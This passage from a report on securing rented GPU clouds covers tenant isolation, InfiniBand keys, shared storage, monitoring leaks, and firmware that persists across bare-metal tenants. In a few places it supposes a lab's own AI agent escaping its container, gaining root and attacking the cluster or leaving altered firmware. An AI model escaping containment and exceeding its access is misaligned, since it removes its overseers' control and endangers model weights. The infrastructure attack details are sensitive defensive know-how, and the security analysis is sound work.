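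Frontier labs probably don't have to fear this attack yet. All four vulnerable cards are workstation models with GDDR6 memory. The team saw no flips on several newer cards, or on the one card it tried with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the chips that labs use for training. Nvidia makes the same point, according to CyberInsider. But the HBM card, an A30, was an older model, and the team did not test the HBM3 memory in more recent training chips. ECC looked sufficient before GPUThor, and finding no flips with one set of patterns doesn't prove that a chip is safe either.

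Even on a vulnerable card, the danger to other customers depends on how the provider divides the machine. A tenant who has a whole server or a VM with its own GPUs usually has root there already, so an attack that ends in root on that machine gains them nothing. The attack matters if customers take turns on a single GPU or if their containers share a host. The demonstration with ECC on had no other user on the GPU, and the method relies on predicting where the GPU will place data, which is easier when nobody else is using it. The full attack is therefore still undemonstrated against a neighbor on a busy GPU with ECC on, but crashing a GPU that a neighbor is using is clearly feasible. About once an hour, the attack on the A6000 caused an error that ECC could not repair, and each such error forces a reset. After the ninth in one section of memory, the card marks itself as defective, and the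 provider may have to replace it.

In April, EGI SVG (2026), the security group of a European network of research computing centers, told its members to avoid putting several tenants on one GPU. After GPUThor, Nvidia recommended using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-center cards where security matters more, and reviewing how tenants share GPUs, according to OSG (2026). Lin and colleagues rented three of their four card types from a cloud provider that hadn't followed earlier advice to use ECC and gave customers no way to turn it on. They notified the provider.

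### How hyperscalers and CoreWeave place GPU customers

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud sell most of their GPU capacity as VMs. Their largest ordinary GPU VMs use all eight GPUs in a server, so the customer runs under a hypervisor and normally doesn't share the server with other customers. Customers who rent smaller VMs may share a server, but a hypervisor separates them. Hyperscalers also offer physical servers reserved for one customer, and Oracle rents out its biggest GPU servers as bare metal.

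This covers the machines that customers rent directly. Hyperscalers also sell managed AI services, where the customer hands over a model or a container and doesn't see what it runs on. Wiz says Nvidia's toolkit underlies such services at all the major clouds, and lists earlier isolation flaws it found at Azure, IBM and Alibaba Cloud. A lab that buys a managed service from a hyperscaler should ask, as it would ask a neocloud, whether another customer's container ever runs in the same VM as its own.

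CoreWeave gets a similar result without a hypervisor by giving each customer whole servers and enforcing network rules on the DPU. A customer who escapes from a container gets root on a server that no other customer uses, and would have to break the DPU's rules or the provider's management systems to go further. A container flaw at CoreWeave is therefore about as serious for other customers as one at a hyperscaler, and far less serious than one at a provider that runs different customers' containers on the same server.

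Hypervisor-based and bare-metal hosting differ in how much of the server the tenant can access. Under a hypervisor, the tenant sees mostly simulated hardware, and the provider keeps the firmware out of reach. A bare-metal tenant has root on the real machine, so the provider has to lock down the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the data processing unit (DPU). Bare metal is a sound choice if the provider does this properly, but a mistake could let the tenant reach components that the next tenant will also depend on. A hypervisor would block that access despite some of these mistakes.

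### Why large labs escape most of this and small customers do not

A lab that rents a whole bare-metal cluster shares no servers or GPUs with other customers, and if it runs its own Kubernetes, it shares no control plane either. Another customer can no longer get in through the toolkit flaws, the driver flaws, the bit flips or the route used in the takeover case. According to Nanos and colleagues, this is one reason frontier labs insist on such clusters.

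Attackers who are already inside the cluster can still exploit these flaws. If one of the lab's own AI agents escapes its container, it gets root on a server that may hold model weights or the credentials for a training run. A poisoned public container image would give an outsider the same access. The tenant of a bare-metal cluster administers the operating system, so the lab is now largely responsible for patching the toolkit and the driver. A lab running a two-year-old toolkit has the same vulnerability as the provider in the audit, although only the lab's own staff and software could exploit it.

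Small customers seldom have this choice. A startup or university group that needs one GPU won't pay for a server with eight, and a provider that rents out single GPUs cheaply has a strong reason to rent the other seven to other customers. Such a customer should insist on its own VM with a whole GPU. Neoclouds as well as hyperscalers often offer this, but the customer has to ask, because a provider can describe containers and VMs in nearly the same way. Customers of inference providers are in a worse position, because they send their data to a company that may itself be a small tenant, and they usually can't find out who else is on its servers.

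## Separating customers on shared networks, storage and monitoring systems

A lab that rents whole servers keeps other customers' programs off those servers, but it still shares the network that connects them. A provider usually builds one large network and divides it in software, so it can assign any free server to any customer without moving cables. Storage and monitoring systems are also cheaper to run when all customers share them.

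The provider then has to set the boundary between customers separately on the frontend, backend and management networks, the storage system and the monitoring system. Netris' *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026) recommends defining each customer once, translating that definition into every network's settings, and constantly checking that the settings still match it. Netris sells software that does this, but the audit supports its concern, since Nanos and colleagues saw information about other customers through mistakes in all five systems.

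### Virtual networks and firewalls on the frontend

Providers divide the frontend network, which is ordinary Ethernet, into virtual networks. A VLAN adds a 12-bit number to each packet, and switches deliver the packet only to ports with the same number. This allows about 4,000 networks. VXLAN wraps each packet inside another and uses a 24-bit number, which allows about 16 million networks and lets each one span many buildings. With either technique, the provider can give each tenant a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network with no route to other tenants.

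Some providers instead put customers on a common network and rely on firewall rules to keep them apart. If an engineer forgets a rule, one customer may be able to reach another. In a VPC, a forgotten route usually means that two machines can't communicate, which is a safer failure that somebody soon reports. Nanos and colleagues therefore consider it bad design to rely on firewalls instead of giving each customer a VPC.

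On one cluster, they found no firewall running on the servers and had to ask the provider what else blocked connections between the servers. The provider also confirmed that a single infrastructure key it held could log in to every server as root without a password. Anyone who stole that key would have controlled the whole cluster.

CoreWeave enforces its network rules on the DPUs and uses VXLAN for its VPCs. According to CoreWeave's *Nimbus*, the switches above the servers only forward packets, so the company can move a server to another customer without reconfiguring the switches. Nvidia's *Network Isolation* describes a similar arrangement in NICo, Nvidia's software for running bare-metal clouds. Each VPC has its own routing table on the DPU, and further rules block tenants from reaching the management networks.

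### InfiniBand partitions and keys

On an InfiniBand backend network, a central program called the subnet manager discovers the devices and gives them addresses. It controls which devices may communicate by assigning each port to one or more partitions. Every ordinary packet carries a partition key (P_Key), and the network card or switch discards the packet if the key doesn't match.

A P_Key has 16 bits. The first marks full (1) or limited (0) membership, and the other 15 name the partition. Nvidia's *Security in InfiniBand* gives the rule: two ports can communicate if their 15-bit values match and at least one of the ports is a full member. Two limited members of the same partition can't communicate. Engineers write these keys in hexadecimal:

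| P_Key | First bit | Partition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0xFFFF | 1 | 0x7FFF | Full member of the default partition |
| 0x7FFF | 0 | 0x7FFF | Limited member of the default partition |
| 0xA601 | 1 | 0x2601 | Full member of partition 0x2601 |

Every device belongs to the default partition because the subnet manager uses that partition to reach devices. If the manager is a full member and all customers' servers are limited members, each server can use the partition to communicate with the manager but not with other servers. Each customer's servers communicate with one another over a second partition, in which they are all full members.

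The partition check doesn't cover the packets that the subnet manager uses to configure devices. A tenant with root on a bare-metal server may be able to send these packets to map the network or try to change the partitions. The management key (M_Key) defends against this by acting like a password on each port. The port rejects configuration requests that lack the key, though at the key's weaker settings the port still answers requests to read its configuration.

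The SA_Key protects the Subnet Administrator, a directory that runs beside the subnet manager and handles queries about the network. Sensitive operations, such as adding or deleting records, require this key. Other keys cover diagnostic tools and SHARP, a feature that lets InfiniBand switches add up partial results for the GPUs. SHARP speeds up some training jobs, but the shared switches then process customers' data. For its highest-security customers, CoreWeave does not allow SHARP on InfiniBand networks with several tenants, according to Nanos and colleagues.

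None of these keys encrypts anything. Nvidia's security guide states that they "are not involved in cryptographic operations" and serve as access tokens, although a promotional Nvidia article describes tenants on the same network as "cryptographically and logically separated". Partitions can therefore stop another tenant from joining a lab's network, but they don't hide the traffic from someone who controls a switch.

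### The leftover default partition and the rushed cluster

One provider in the audit had created a new partition with the key 0xA601 but left the key 0xFFFF active, which gives full membership of the default partition. Nanos and colleagues queried the directory once and got 532 host names and endpoints, which revealed other customers and the provider's internal partitions. They stopped there and told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key.

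Nvidia's *Practical Guidelines* give slightly different advice, which is to keep the default partition but make every customer's server a limited member of it. In this case the provider would have had to change one bit, replacing 0xFFFF with 0x7FFF.

The testers showed only that they could see the names. Full members of a common partition can also send each other traffic, but reading another server's memory requires a key that the program on that server hands out. The mistake had removed one barrier, but nobody tested whether the key requirement still protected the servers' memory.

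The other case involved the cluster that a provider said it had handed over in a rush. The provider had put the testers' four servers in their own partition, 0x7001, and also in the default partition, 0x7FFF. The servers couldn't reach one another in a simple connection test, yet the testers could list 80 nodes on the network. The provider also hadn't set an M_Key.

Nanos and colleagues attribute the 80 visible nodes to full membership of the default partition, but the missing M_Key could also explain them. Tools that map an InfiniBand network generally use the management packets that partitions don't cover. Both partition keys start with a 0 bit, which would mean limited membership if they came straight from the ports' own tables. Limited members can't communicate with each other, which would explain the failed connection test. However, some software leaves out the membership bit when it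 displays a partition, so the testers may be right. If the missing M_Key was the cause, correcting the partitions alone would not have hidden the other nodes.

The provider said it had skipped the M_Key in its hurry to deliver the machines, which is plausible. According to Nanos and colleagues, many providers in the 2025 round handed over clusters weeks late and rushed to change their services to meet the published criteria. But haste is a poor excuse for omitting a security control, because customers don't notice when one is missing. The provider had to fix the network before the tests could run, since the servers couldn't communicate. The cluster would work without an M_Key, however, so a paying customer could have used it for years without finding out.

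The testers found more cases in 2025, when many providers gave them a supposedly isolated cluster of two or four servers. The testers should have seen only 16 or 32 endpoints, but they could see far more.

### Why providers get InfiniBand wrong, and what Nvidia recommends

Nanos and colleagues blame a shortage of people who know InfiniBand, which they attribute mainly to Nvidia's poor documentation. Ethernet engineers, by contrast, have well-established tools for virtual networks from companies such as Cisco and Arista. When Oracle introduced InfiniBand for its GB200 servers, its engineers found mostly high-level overviews, so they worked with the hardware vendor on undocumented details and joined the InfiniBand trade association to read the specifications. A young company with a small network team would find this much harder. Nvidia concedes that customers underuse the security features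 because they understand InfiniBand less well than Ethernet.

Nvidia now recommends the following:

- The provider creates one partition per tenant and makes every server a limited member of the default partition.
- It turns on the keys for every type of management traffic in use, with random values, and replaces them every 24 hours.
- It lists the devices that may act as subnet manager.
- As further layers, it gives the subnet manager a fixed map of the network and blocks customers' servers from sending its type of packet.

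The fixed map matters because the subnet manager assigns partitions by GUID, a 64-bit identifier on each network card. Oracle found that a tenant with root on a bare-metal server can change the GUID, and Nvidia's security guide warns that an untrusted card could report a false one, though Nvidia has also called faking a GUID "nearly impossible". If the subnet manager detects a duplicate GUID and has no map, it may shut out both cards, including the legitimate customer's. The map lists which port each GUID belongs on, so the subnet manager can disable only the impostor's port.

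Nvidia also offers ready-made security profiles, which cut setup from hours or days to minutes. The Bare Metal Cloud profile, meant for networks with several tenants, turns on partitions. Only Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds the full set of management keys and limits on how many requests a server may send. A provider could therefore truthfully say that it uses Nvidia's multi-tenant profile and still rely on partitions alone, which Nanos and colleagues consider a demonstrably weaker defense. A lab should ask which profile the provider uses, and can also ask for the "Security Health Score" from Nvidia's new automatic check of the settings.

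Checks like these matter because settings drift as servers come and go. Nvidia's *InfiniBand Partitioning* says that NICo compares the actual partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds by default. NICo raises an alert if a server has full membership of the default partition, the mistake behind the 532 names. It also doesn't release a server to the next tenant until the old partition membership is gone.

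### What hyperscalers and neoclouds document

Oracle has published the most detailed account of an InfiniBand network with tenants who have root on bare-metal servers. Each cluster gets its own partition, which both the network card and the switch enforce. Customers can't load modified firmware onto the card. Oracle gives every device a different management key and replaces the keys daily. It says most operators use one key for the whole network. Oracle builds its map of devices from GUIDs (hardware identifiers) collected in the factory. During setup, it also locks a firewall in the card's firmware so that the server can't send subnet management packets, even when the subnet manager is temporarily absent and can't enforce its keys.

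Oracle's older clusters use RoCE, which provides the same direct memory access between servers over Ethernet. Each server must authenticate before it can use the backend network, and Oracle then configures the server's switch port for its cluster. The authentication system runs on a separate network. RoCE lets a provider use familiar Ethernet tools, though engineers can misconfigure these too.

Microsoft publishes much less. It says that Azure VMs can communicate over InfiniBand only with VMs in the same group, called a scale set. Microsoft's *Set up Message Passing Interface for HPC* mentions partition keys as the means of isolation. AWS and Google Cloud mostly build their GPU clusters on their own Ethernet-based networks, where the InfiniBand keys do not apply.

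CoreWeave offers both InfiniBand and RoCE, and uses one partition key (P_Key) per tenant on InfiniBand. Nebius' *InfiniBand™ networking for Compute virtual machines with GPUs* describes a separate P_Key for each GPU cluster, which also separates two clusters of the same customer. It doesn't mention the M_Key or the SA_Key. Nebius may still use them, since few providers publish such settings, but a customer would have to ask. Oracle's account is also self-reported, and no outsider has published a test of it.

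A very large lab can rent a backend network that no other customer uses. The management keys are still useful there, because without them an intruder or an AI agent with root on one of the lab's servers could attack the rest of the cluster through the network.

One NVL72 rack can serve several customers, so even a lab that rents these racks may share them. The 72 GPUs in a rack communicate over NVLink, a third network with its own partitions. Nanos and colleagues found that some providers rent out 16 of a rack's 18 servers and may use the other two as spares or for other customers' work. In that case, keeping customers separate also depends on correct NVLink partitions, unless the contract reserves the whole rack.

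### Shared storage

The network should let each customer reach only its own part of the shared storage system, and the storage servers should check which customer is requesting which volume. The audit found mistakes in both. Some storage servers did not enforce volume permissions correctly. Customers could also reach the physical network underneath the virtual ones, where VXLAN no longer separates them.

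Nanos and colleagues list both among the ways they saw information about other tenants. They don't report opening anyone's files, but labs keep their checkpoints in this storage, so the stakes are still high. File permissions alone are weak protection against a tenant with root access. Many file systems for large clusters accept whatever user identity the connecting machine sends, and a tenant with root can send any identity. The storage servers therefore have to identify the customer in a way the customer's machine can't fake, such as through a separate network or a cryptographic login.

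Nvidia's *Networking Physical Topologies* describes a reference design that gives each tenant both shared and dedicated storage. A lab can ask for dedicated storage, or encrypt its checkpoints before writing them so that a mistake in the storage system exposes only unreadable data. If it encrypts them, it has to protect the keys, which its GPU servers need whenever they load a checkpoint.

### Management networks

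The management network connects the servers' BMCs, the switches' administrative ports and the DPUs' management ports. Nvidia's design physically isolates it from users because tenants' programs have no reason to reach it, but some providers in the audit left it open to tenants.

Access to a switch could be even more dangerous than access to a BMC, because switches enforce many of the boundaries between customers. Nanos and colleagues therefore consider it bad design to let any customer log in to a switch on a shared network.

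### The dashboard with access to everyone's data

The monitoring system that exposed a national intelligence agency's information consisted of two common open-source programs, Prometheus, which collects and stores measurements, and Grafana, which displays them as charts. The first dashboard the testers received showed their own four servers and one machine belonging to someone else. They reported this, and the provider corrected the display.

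The testers then found that the dashboard got its data with a Prometheus key that could read every customer's records, and only the display limited what each customer saw. When they used the key to query Prometheus directly, it returned logs and measurements for every customer. They considered this a bad design from the start, because one manually configured token was all that separated a customer from everyone else's records.

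Besides GPU use and project names, the records showed how many requests came in to customers who served AI models and how quickly the models began to answer. A competitor could use these figures to estimate how much business those customers had. The records also showed the customers of companies that resold GPUs, and measurements from the provider's firewalls and switches. The testers also found web pages for administering other tenants' servers, which may have had a published flaw, but they didn't try to exploit it.

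To fix such a system, the provider has to enforce the separation where it stores the data, either by giving each customer a key that reads only that customer's records or by running a separate database for each. Prometheus has no built-in per-customer permissions, so the provider has to add them.

A lab on bare metal can run its own monitoring for its jobs, which keeps project names and request counts out of the provider's database. The provider still needs temperatures, hardware errors and network measurements to repair machines, and these show when a training run starts, stops or fails. The lab can at least ask who else can query that database, and whether the provider's employees need the lab's permission to do so. Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design if employees can query the database without that permission.

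## What a bare-metal server keeps when it changes customers

Bare-metal customers never share a server at the same time, but they often use the same one in turn. When a contract ends or a machine breaks, the provider takes the server back and later assigns it to another customer. Every previous bare-metal tenant has had root access to it.

Reinstalling the operating system replaces the files on the boot drive. But a GPU server also contains several smaller computers and controllers that run their own software, called firmware, from flash chips. These chips keep their contents without power, and the installer doesn't write to them. If a tenant has changed the firmware, the change is still there when the next tenant logs in to what looks like a new machine, and it puts that next tenant at risk. A tenant's data can also remain on drives and sometimes in memory, which puts that tenant at risk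 after it leaves.

### Where data and altered code remain

| Part | After a reboot | After a disk wipe | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Firmware, accounts, passwords and logs remain | The same | Rewriting its flash, then setting new accounts and passwords |
| Main-board firmware | Code and settings remain | The same | Rewriting the flash and resetting the stored settings |
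| Network cards and DPUs | Firmware remains, and on a DPU also its operating system and files | The same | Rewriting the firmware and reinstalling the DPU's operating system |
| GPU firmware | Firmware and some settings remain | The same | Rewriting the firmware and restoring the settings |
| Drives | All data remain | Traces can remain in spare areas that the server can't address, and so does the drive's own firmware | The drive's built-in erase command, or destruction if the drive can't run it |
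| GPU memory | Usually empty, but data may survive a reset that keeps the power on | Contents remain until something overwrites them | Overwriting it or cutting the power |
| Host memory | Data may survive a restart that keeps the power on | Contents remain until something overwrites them | Overwriting it or cutting the power |

The BMC doesn't restart with the server. It draws standby power whenever the machine is plugged in, so only unplugging the machine stops it.

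Nanos and colleagues point out that a DPU keeps its software in its own storage, so reinstalling the server's operating system does not replace it. When the DPU is in its default mode, a tenant with root access can install a new system on it. Because the DPU enforces the network rules, one that has been tampered with could copy or redirect the next tenant's traffic.

GPUs keep some settings too. On many Nvidia models, a user with root can turn off error-correcting code, and it stays off after a restart.

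### Cloudborne

In 2018, the firmware security company Eclypsium tested whether firmware changes on a server in IBM's SoftLayer cloud would carry over to the next customer. It chose SoftLayer partly because some of its servers used Supermicro boards that Eclypsium already knew were vulnerable, according to Tech Monitor. Eclypsium rented a server and confirmed that its BMC had the latest firmware. It then changed a single bit in that firmware, added a BMC account and returned the server. When it rented the same machine again, IBM's process had removed the account but not the firmware change. Eclypsium published the result, which became known as Cloudborne, in *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019).

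IBM responded the day before publication. According to The Register (2019), it had begun rewriting the firmware of every BMC before giving the server to another customer, even if the BMC reported that its firmware was up to date. It also erased the BMC's logs and generated new passwords.

IBM still rated the flaw as low severity. According to SC Media, it argued that such attacks are difficult because a BMC has little processing power and memory, and that each client's BMCs had their own private network. Eclypsium disagreed with the rating. Its vice president of engineering told Data Center Knowledge that almost everybody was ignoring firmware, ITPro Today reports.

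Later events support Eclypsium. In 2021, researchers found iLOBleed, malware that had been in the BMCs of HPE servers since about 2020 and could wipe their disks on command. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) uses it to show why a firmware version number proves little. When an administrator upgraded the firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and stayed in place. IBM's rule of reflashing every BMC is good, but it works only if the old firmware can't interfere with the reflash.

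### How a tenant gets into the BMC, and what the BMC can then do

A tenant with root often doesn't need a BMC password. Moore found that OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC system, treats commands from the server itself as coming from an administrator unless the operator turns on a restriction. HPE built a similar automatic login into one generation of its BMCs. Some older BMC chips also let the server read and write all of the BMC's memory, a flaw that became public in January 2019. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of its own servers, explained that someone could use this flaw to install malware on the BMC from the server and keep a foothold there. These risks are a good reason to disable the links between server and BMC, as CoreWeave does.

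An altered BMC can then be used to attack the next tenant, because it controls how the server starts, as Nvidia notes. On one HPE model, the BMC can read and write a 16-megabyte window of the server's memory without the operating system detecting it, and researchers have used this to recover encryption keys from a locked machine. On Dell servers, the BMC supplies files that the main-board firmware runs before any operating system loads. Reinstalling the operating system does not protect the next tenant against either method.

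Attackers can also reach the BMC over the network. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, which many server makers use. An attacker could skip the login by changing one header in a web request. In June, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are exploiting. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Some providers in the SemiAnalysis audit had left their management networks open to tenants. At such a provider, a flaw like this would let one customer tamper with another's server without renting it first.

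BMC flaws have become easier to find. Moore's team used 38 billion AI tokens in a month to search the firmware of 40 vendors and confirmed 123 findings, some by running code on real servers. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company, runZero, lists OpenBMC and products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell and AMI among those affected. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) gave details of critical OpenBMC flaws that let an attacker bypass the login and gain higher privileges.

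Many BMCs are also reachable from the internet, though no provider should expose them. Moore found 83,659 in a scan, after excluding about 28,000 likely decoys. Another team found 36,872 across corporate, cloud and AI data centers (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). The counts differ widely, so neither is precise, and neither shows how many belong to neoclouds.

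None of these reports describes an attacker who altered a rented server and then spied on its next customer. But such an attack would be hard to notice, and Cloudborne showed that a firmware change can remain after the provider reclaims the server.

### When the firmware check itself fails

Manufacturers try to prevent tampering by signing firmware. Before the BMC installs an update, it computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the file's important parts and checks it against the manufacturer's signature. A change to any of those parts should change the digest.

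Supermicro's check had a basic mistake, which Nvidia's security researchers found and which became public in January 2025. The uploaded file itself contained the list of parts to check. An attacker could move the genuine parts to unused space, change the list to point there, and put new code where the BMC would run it, and the digest would still match. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), from the firmware security company Binarly, showed that Supermicro's repair was incomplete and reported a similar flaw on other boards. Supermicro repaired both, but Binarly got around those repairs too. The final patches came in January 2026, after more than a year and three rounds of fixes.

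One of the boards had a root of trust, a hardware feature that checks firmware as the BMC starts. It checked only the bootloader, the first program to run, and not the operating system the bootloader loads, so Binarly's altered operating system still ran.

The last fixes appear sound and also prevent an attacker from going back to an older, vulnerable version. But Ivanov (2026, *Have you patched?*) notes that Supermicro kept the same signing keys. On one board, the new check also runs inside the BMC's operating system, where an attacker with root could bypass it.

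The two boards are not GPU servers, but Binarly says a wide range of Supermicro products used the first of the flawed designs. An attacker would need administrator access to the BMC, which a bare-metal tenant may be able to get from the server. A provider that relied on Supermicro's signatures during 2025 to keep out altered firmware had less protection than it probably believed.

### Network booting

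Reinstalling a server usually begins with a network boot. The main-board firmware downloads a small program over the network and runs it, and that program installs everything else. CoreWeave's clean restarts work this way. The method doesn't rely on the old contents of the drives, but the main-board firmware has to process whatever the network sends before an operating system is running to protect it.

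Much of this firmware derives from EDK II, open reference code that manufacturers adapt. In 2024, researchers disclosed a set of flaws, known as PixieFail, in EDK II's network code. Some of them could let an attacker run code. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, attackers can exploit them only if network booting is on. But a provider that reinstalls servers over the network needs it on.

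Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) cites an October 2026 Ars Technica report of a boot-firmware flaw that is rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity and affects most of the world's server vendors. *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes what may be the same flaw, an EDK II bug that Anthropic and Google found and that exposes servers during network boot. The provider has to get a fix from the maker of each server model, so a mixed fleet takes longer to repair.

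Secure Boot, which is supposed to stop a server from starting unsigned software, has had flaws too. According to CERT/CC, GPU server maker Gigabyte confirmed in July 2026 that a logic error in AMI's motherboard firmware affected its products, and Cisco reported a variant.

Until the fixes arrive, a provider can greatly reduce the risk by isolating the network that servers boot from. An attacker then needs access to the provisioning system or to another machine on that network. The risk is greatest when a customer's running server can answer the boot requests of a server the provider is rebuilding.

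### What drives and memory give away

In September 2026, Cloudflare disclosed that a customer of its container service, which runs many customers' programs on shared servers, could read disk data from earlier workloads (Cloudflare, 2026). According to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026), the storage system handed out space in 64-kilobyte blocks and normally wiped each block first, but Cloudflare's settings skipped the wiping. A new customer could write four kilobytes into a block and then read the other 60, which still held the previous customer's data.

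Researchers from the security firm Accomplish found data left by previous customers in 18 of 24 attempts, and on 20 of 22 machines across four continents. The data included databases, browser profiles and credential files. An attacker could not choose whose data to read, but any customer's credentials would be useful.

Turning the wiping back on stopped the attack, but it did not clean blocks already in running containers' disks or the stored software images from which new containers started. Cloudflare replaced every running container disk, cleared those images and restarted its servers, finishing 15 days after the report, on September 19. It searched its records and found no sign that anyone else had used the method, but it didn't say how far back the records went or when it had introduced the unsafe setting.

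Cloudflare isn't a neocloud, but the same mistake would be worse at a bare-metal provider, which hands over whole drives instead of small blocks. A tenant who received unwiped drives could read them without any trick, and could find gigabytes of a checkpoint instead of 60 kilobytes of arbitrary data.

GPU memory has leaked as well. In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left. On an AMD card running a language model, the researchers reconstructed the model's answers to another user. They did not find the flaw in Nvidia's GPUs. The attack requires two users to share a GPU, or to use it one after the other without its memory being cleared, so powering the GPU off completely between tenants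 prevents it.

Serving software can also leak data while a server stays with one customer. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes a bug that exposed parts of the model's cache to other requests. The cache holds the working data the model builds up while reading a conversation. No reprovisioning procedure would have prevented this, because the server did not change customers.

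### A sound procedure

Two publications from NIST, the US standards institute, cover most of what a provider should do. Its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018) recommend that manufacturers protect firmware from unauthorized changes, detect corruption and restore a good copy. Its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* distinguish three levels of erasure. "Clear" prevents data recovery with ordinary software, "purge" also prevents it with laboratory techniques, and "destroy" also makes the drive unusable. If a server held model weights, the provider should at least purge its drives before giving it to anyone else.

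For a rented GPU server, a sound procedure has six steps:

1. **Cut off.** The provider removes the server from the old tenant's networks and storage, cancels its credentials, and moves it to an isolated network. It then unplugs the machine for a few minutes, which stops the BMC and empties the memory.
2. **Erase.** It runs each drive's built-in erase command, which reaches the spare areas that ordinary overwriting misses, and checks the result. If a drive encrypts everything it stores, erasing its key is enough and takes seconds.
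3. **Reflash.** It rewrites the firmware of the BMC, main board, network cards, DPUs and GPUs, whatever version they report. It should do this through a separate chip or tool where the hardware allows, so that the old firmware doesn't control its own replacement.
4. **Measure.** It computes a digest of each piece of firmware as installed, preferably with a security chip that the former tenant couldn't alter.
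5. **Compare.** It checks the digests against values from the manufacturers, and the settings against its own list. A server that doesn't match stays out of service until someone explains why.
6. **Release.** It sets new BMC passwords, installs the operating system from a signed image and only then connects the server to the next tenant's network.

Skipping one component can undo the cleaning of the others. Moore found that BMCs accept messages from network cards, power supplies and GPU boards without checking a signature, and that flaws in the code that reads these messages could be exploitable. An attacker could therefore use a tampered card to attack a clean BMC.

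BMC passwords need the same care. The IPMI protocol, which many BMCs use for remote control, requires the BMC to store passwords in a recoverable form, so a tenant who broke into the BMC may know them. runZero adds that more devices than ever keep their random factory passwords, which often use so few kinds of characters that modern GPUs can guess them.

Few providers publish how long all this takes. The 45 minutes IBM took in the Cloudborne test covered only installing and configuring the system, not reflashing. Overwriting a typical 3.84-terabyte drive at four gigabytes a second would take 16 minutes, and a server can overwrite its drives in parallel. Flashing a dozen or more components and restarting several times probably takes longer. One to three hours per server is a reasonable guess.

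At $3 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU server earns $24 an hour, so two hours of cleaning cost the provider about $48 in rent. Two hours is about 0.02% of a one-year contract but about 8% of a one-day rental. Providers whose servers change tenants most often therefore need cleaning most and lose the most rent to it. Some providers skip it, and Nanos and colleagues list the lack of automated provisioning among the bad designs they found because it leads providers to pass machines on without rebuilding them. In the audit's takeover case, customers were using the same machines without any reprovisioning.

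### New servers on long contracts

A frontier lab that rents new servers for several years avoids most of this risk, because no one has rented them before. But factory staff, shippers and the provider's technicians have handled the machines, so the lab still needs the measuring and comparing steps.

Repair is the exception, because servers in large clusters fail every week and a provider may replace them from a common pool that includes machines other customers have used. A lab should ask where its replacements come from, and either insist on a reserved pool or require the full procedure for every server that joins its cluster.

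A lab may also need the procedure for servers it is still renting. If an intruder or one of the lab's AI agents gets root on a bare-metal server, reinstalling the operating system may leave altered firmware in place. The provider controls the BMC and usually the DPU, so the lab can't clean the server alone. The lab should agree with the provider in advance on how quickly it will clean a server after an incident.

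### The lab's data on hardware that leaves

When a lab's contract ends, its servers go to another customer. If the provider caches data on local drives, as CoreWeave does, any drive in the cluster may hold parts of a model. If the provider erases the drives properly, the next tenant finds nothing, but the lab usually has to take the provider's word that it did so.

A broken drive is harder to erase because it may not respond to the erase command, yet a specialist may still be able to read its chips. The provider also has a reason to send it to the manufacturer, which may replace it under warranty. A lab can require the provider to keep and destroy broken drives instead, and to record each serial number. GPUs and memory modules are less of a concern when sent for repair because they lose their data without power, but a DPU or BMC may store passwords, certificates and network addresses.

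A lab may have no say when the hardware's owner takes it back. Many neoclouds rent out other companies' GPUs or borrow against their own. If the provider becomes insolvent, a lender could take over servers that still hold customers' data after the staff who would have erased it have left.

The best protection is for the lab to encrypt everything it writes to the drives and keep the master keys outside the provider's systems. The lab can then make the data unreadable by destroying the keys, without anyone's cooperation. The working keys are in the servers' memory and are lost when the power is cut, so little data should be recoverable from a repossessed server if the lab never stored its keys on the server's drives.

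### What providers say they do

Some hyperscalers describe parts of their procedures. Oracle says that a separate card in its bare-metal servers reinstalls firmware before each new customer. AWS says that its security chips keep tenants from changing main-board firmware, that its hypervisor overwrites memory with zeros before reusing it, and that it retires drives according to NIST's guidelines. Preventing tenants from changing firmware is the stronger approach because it leaves much less to undo afterwards.

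CoreWeave restarts servers over the network with a clean operating system, and its locked links to the baseboard management controller (BMC) make tampering harder. Nvidia's NICo software, which a neocloud can adopt, holds a server back from the next customer until its old network memberships are gone. None of these measures alone removes firmware that a tenant has already altered.

A customer can't tell from these general descriptions what happened to a particular server. A lab negotiating with any provider should ask for a record for each machine listing the components the provider reflashed, the digests it measured and the date it erased each drive.

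## Security hardware at hyperscalers and at neoclouds

A bare-metal server has no hypervisor to keep the tenant away from the firmware, so AWS, Google and Microsoft have built hardware that does this and several other jobs. Neoclouds mostly buy such hardware from Nvidia.

Security hardware moves control of the network, the storage and the server's startup onto a separate small computer, often a card in the same machine, so a tenant with root on the main processor can't reconfigure them. Before the main processor starts, a chip also computes a digest of each piece of firmware and compares it with an approved value. Many of these chips can also attest to the result by signing the digests with a key that never leaves the chip, and another machine checks the signature before trusting the server. The chip that all the other checks depend on is called the root of trust.

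### AWS Nitro

AWS introduced its Nitro System in 2017 and uses it in all its modern servers. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes three parts: a set of cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor.

The Nitro Cards handle all of a server's outside connections, including networking, storage and commands from AWS's own systems. They encrypt stored data and, on recent models, traffic between servers. According to AWS, the encryption keys exist unencrypted only in the cards' memory, where neither the customer's code nor AWS's staff can reach them.

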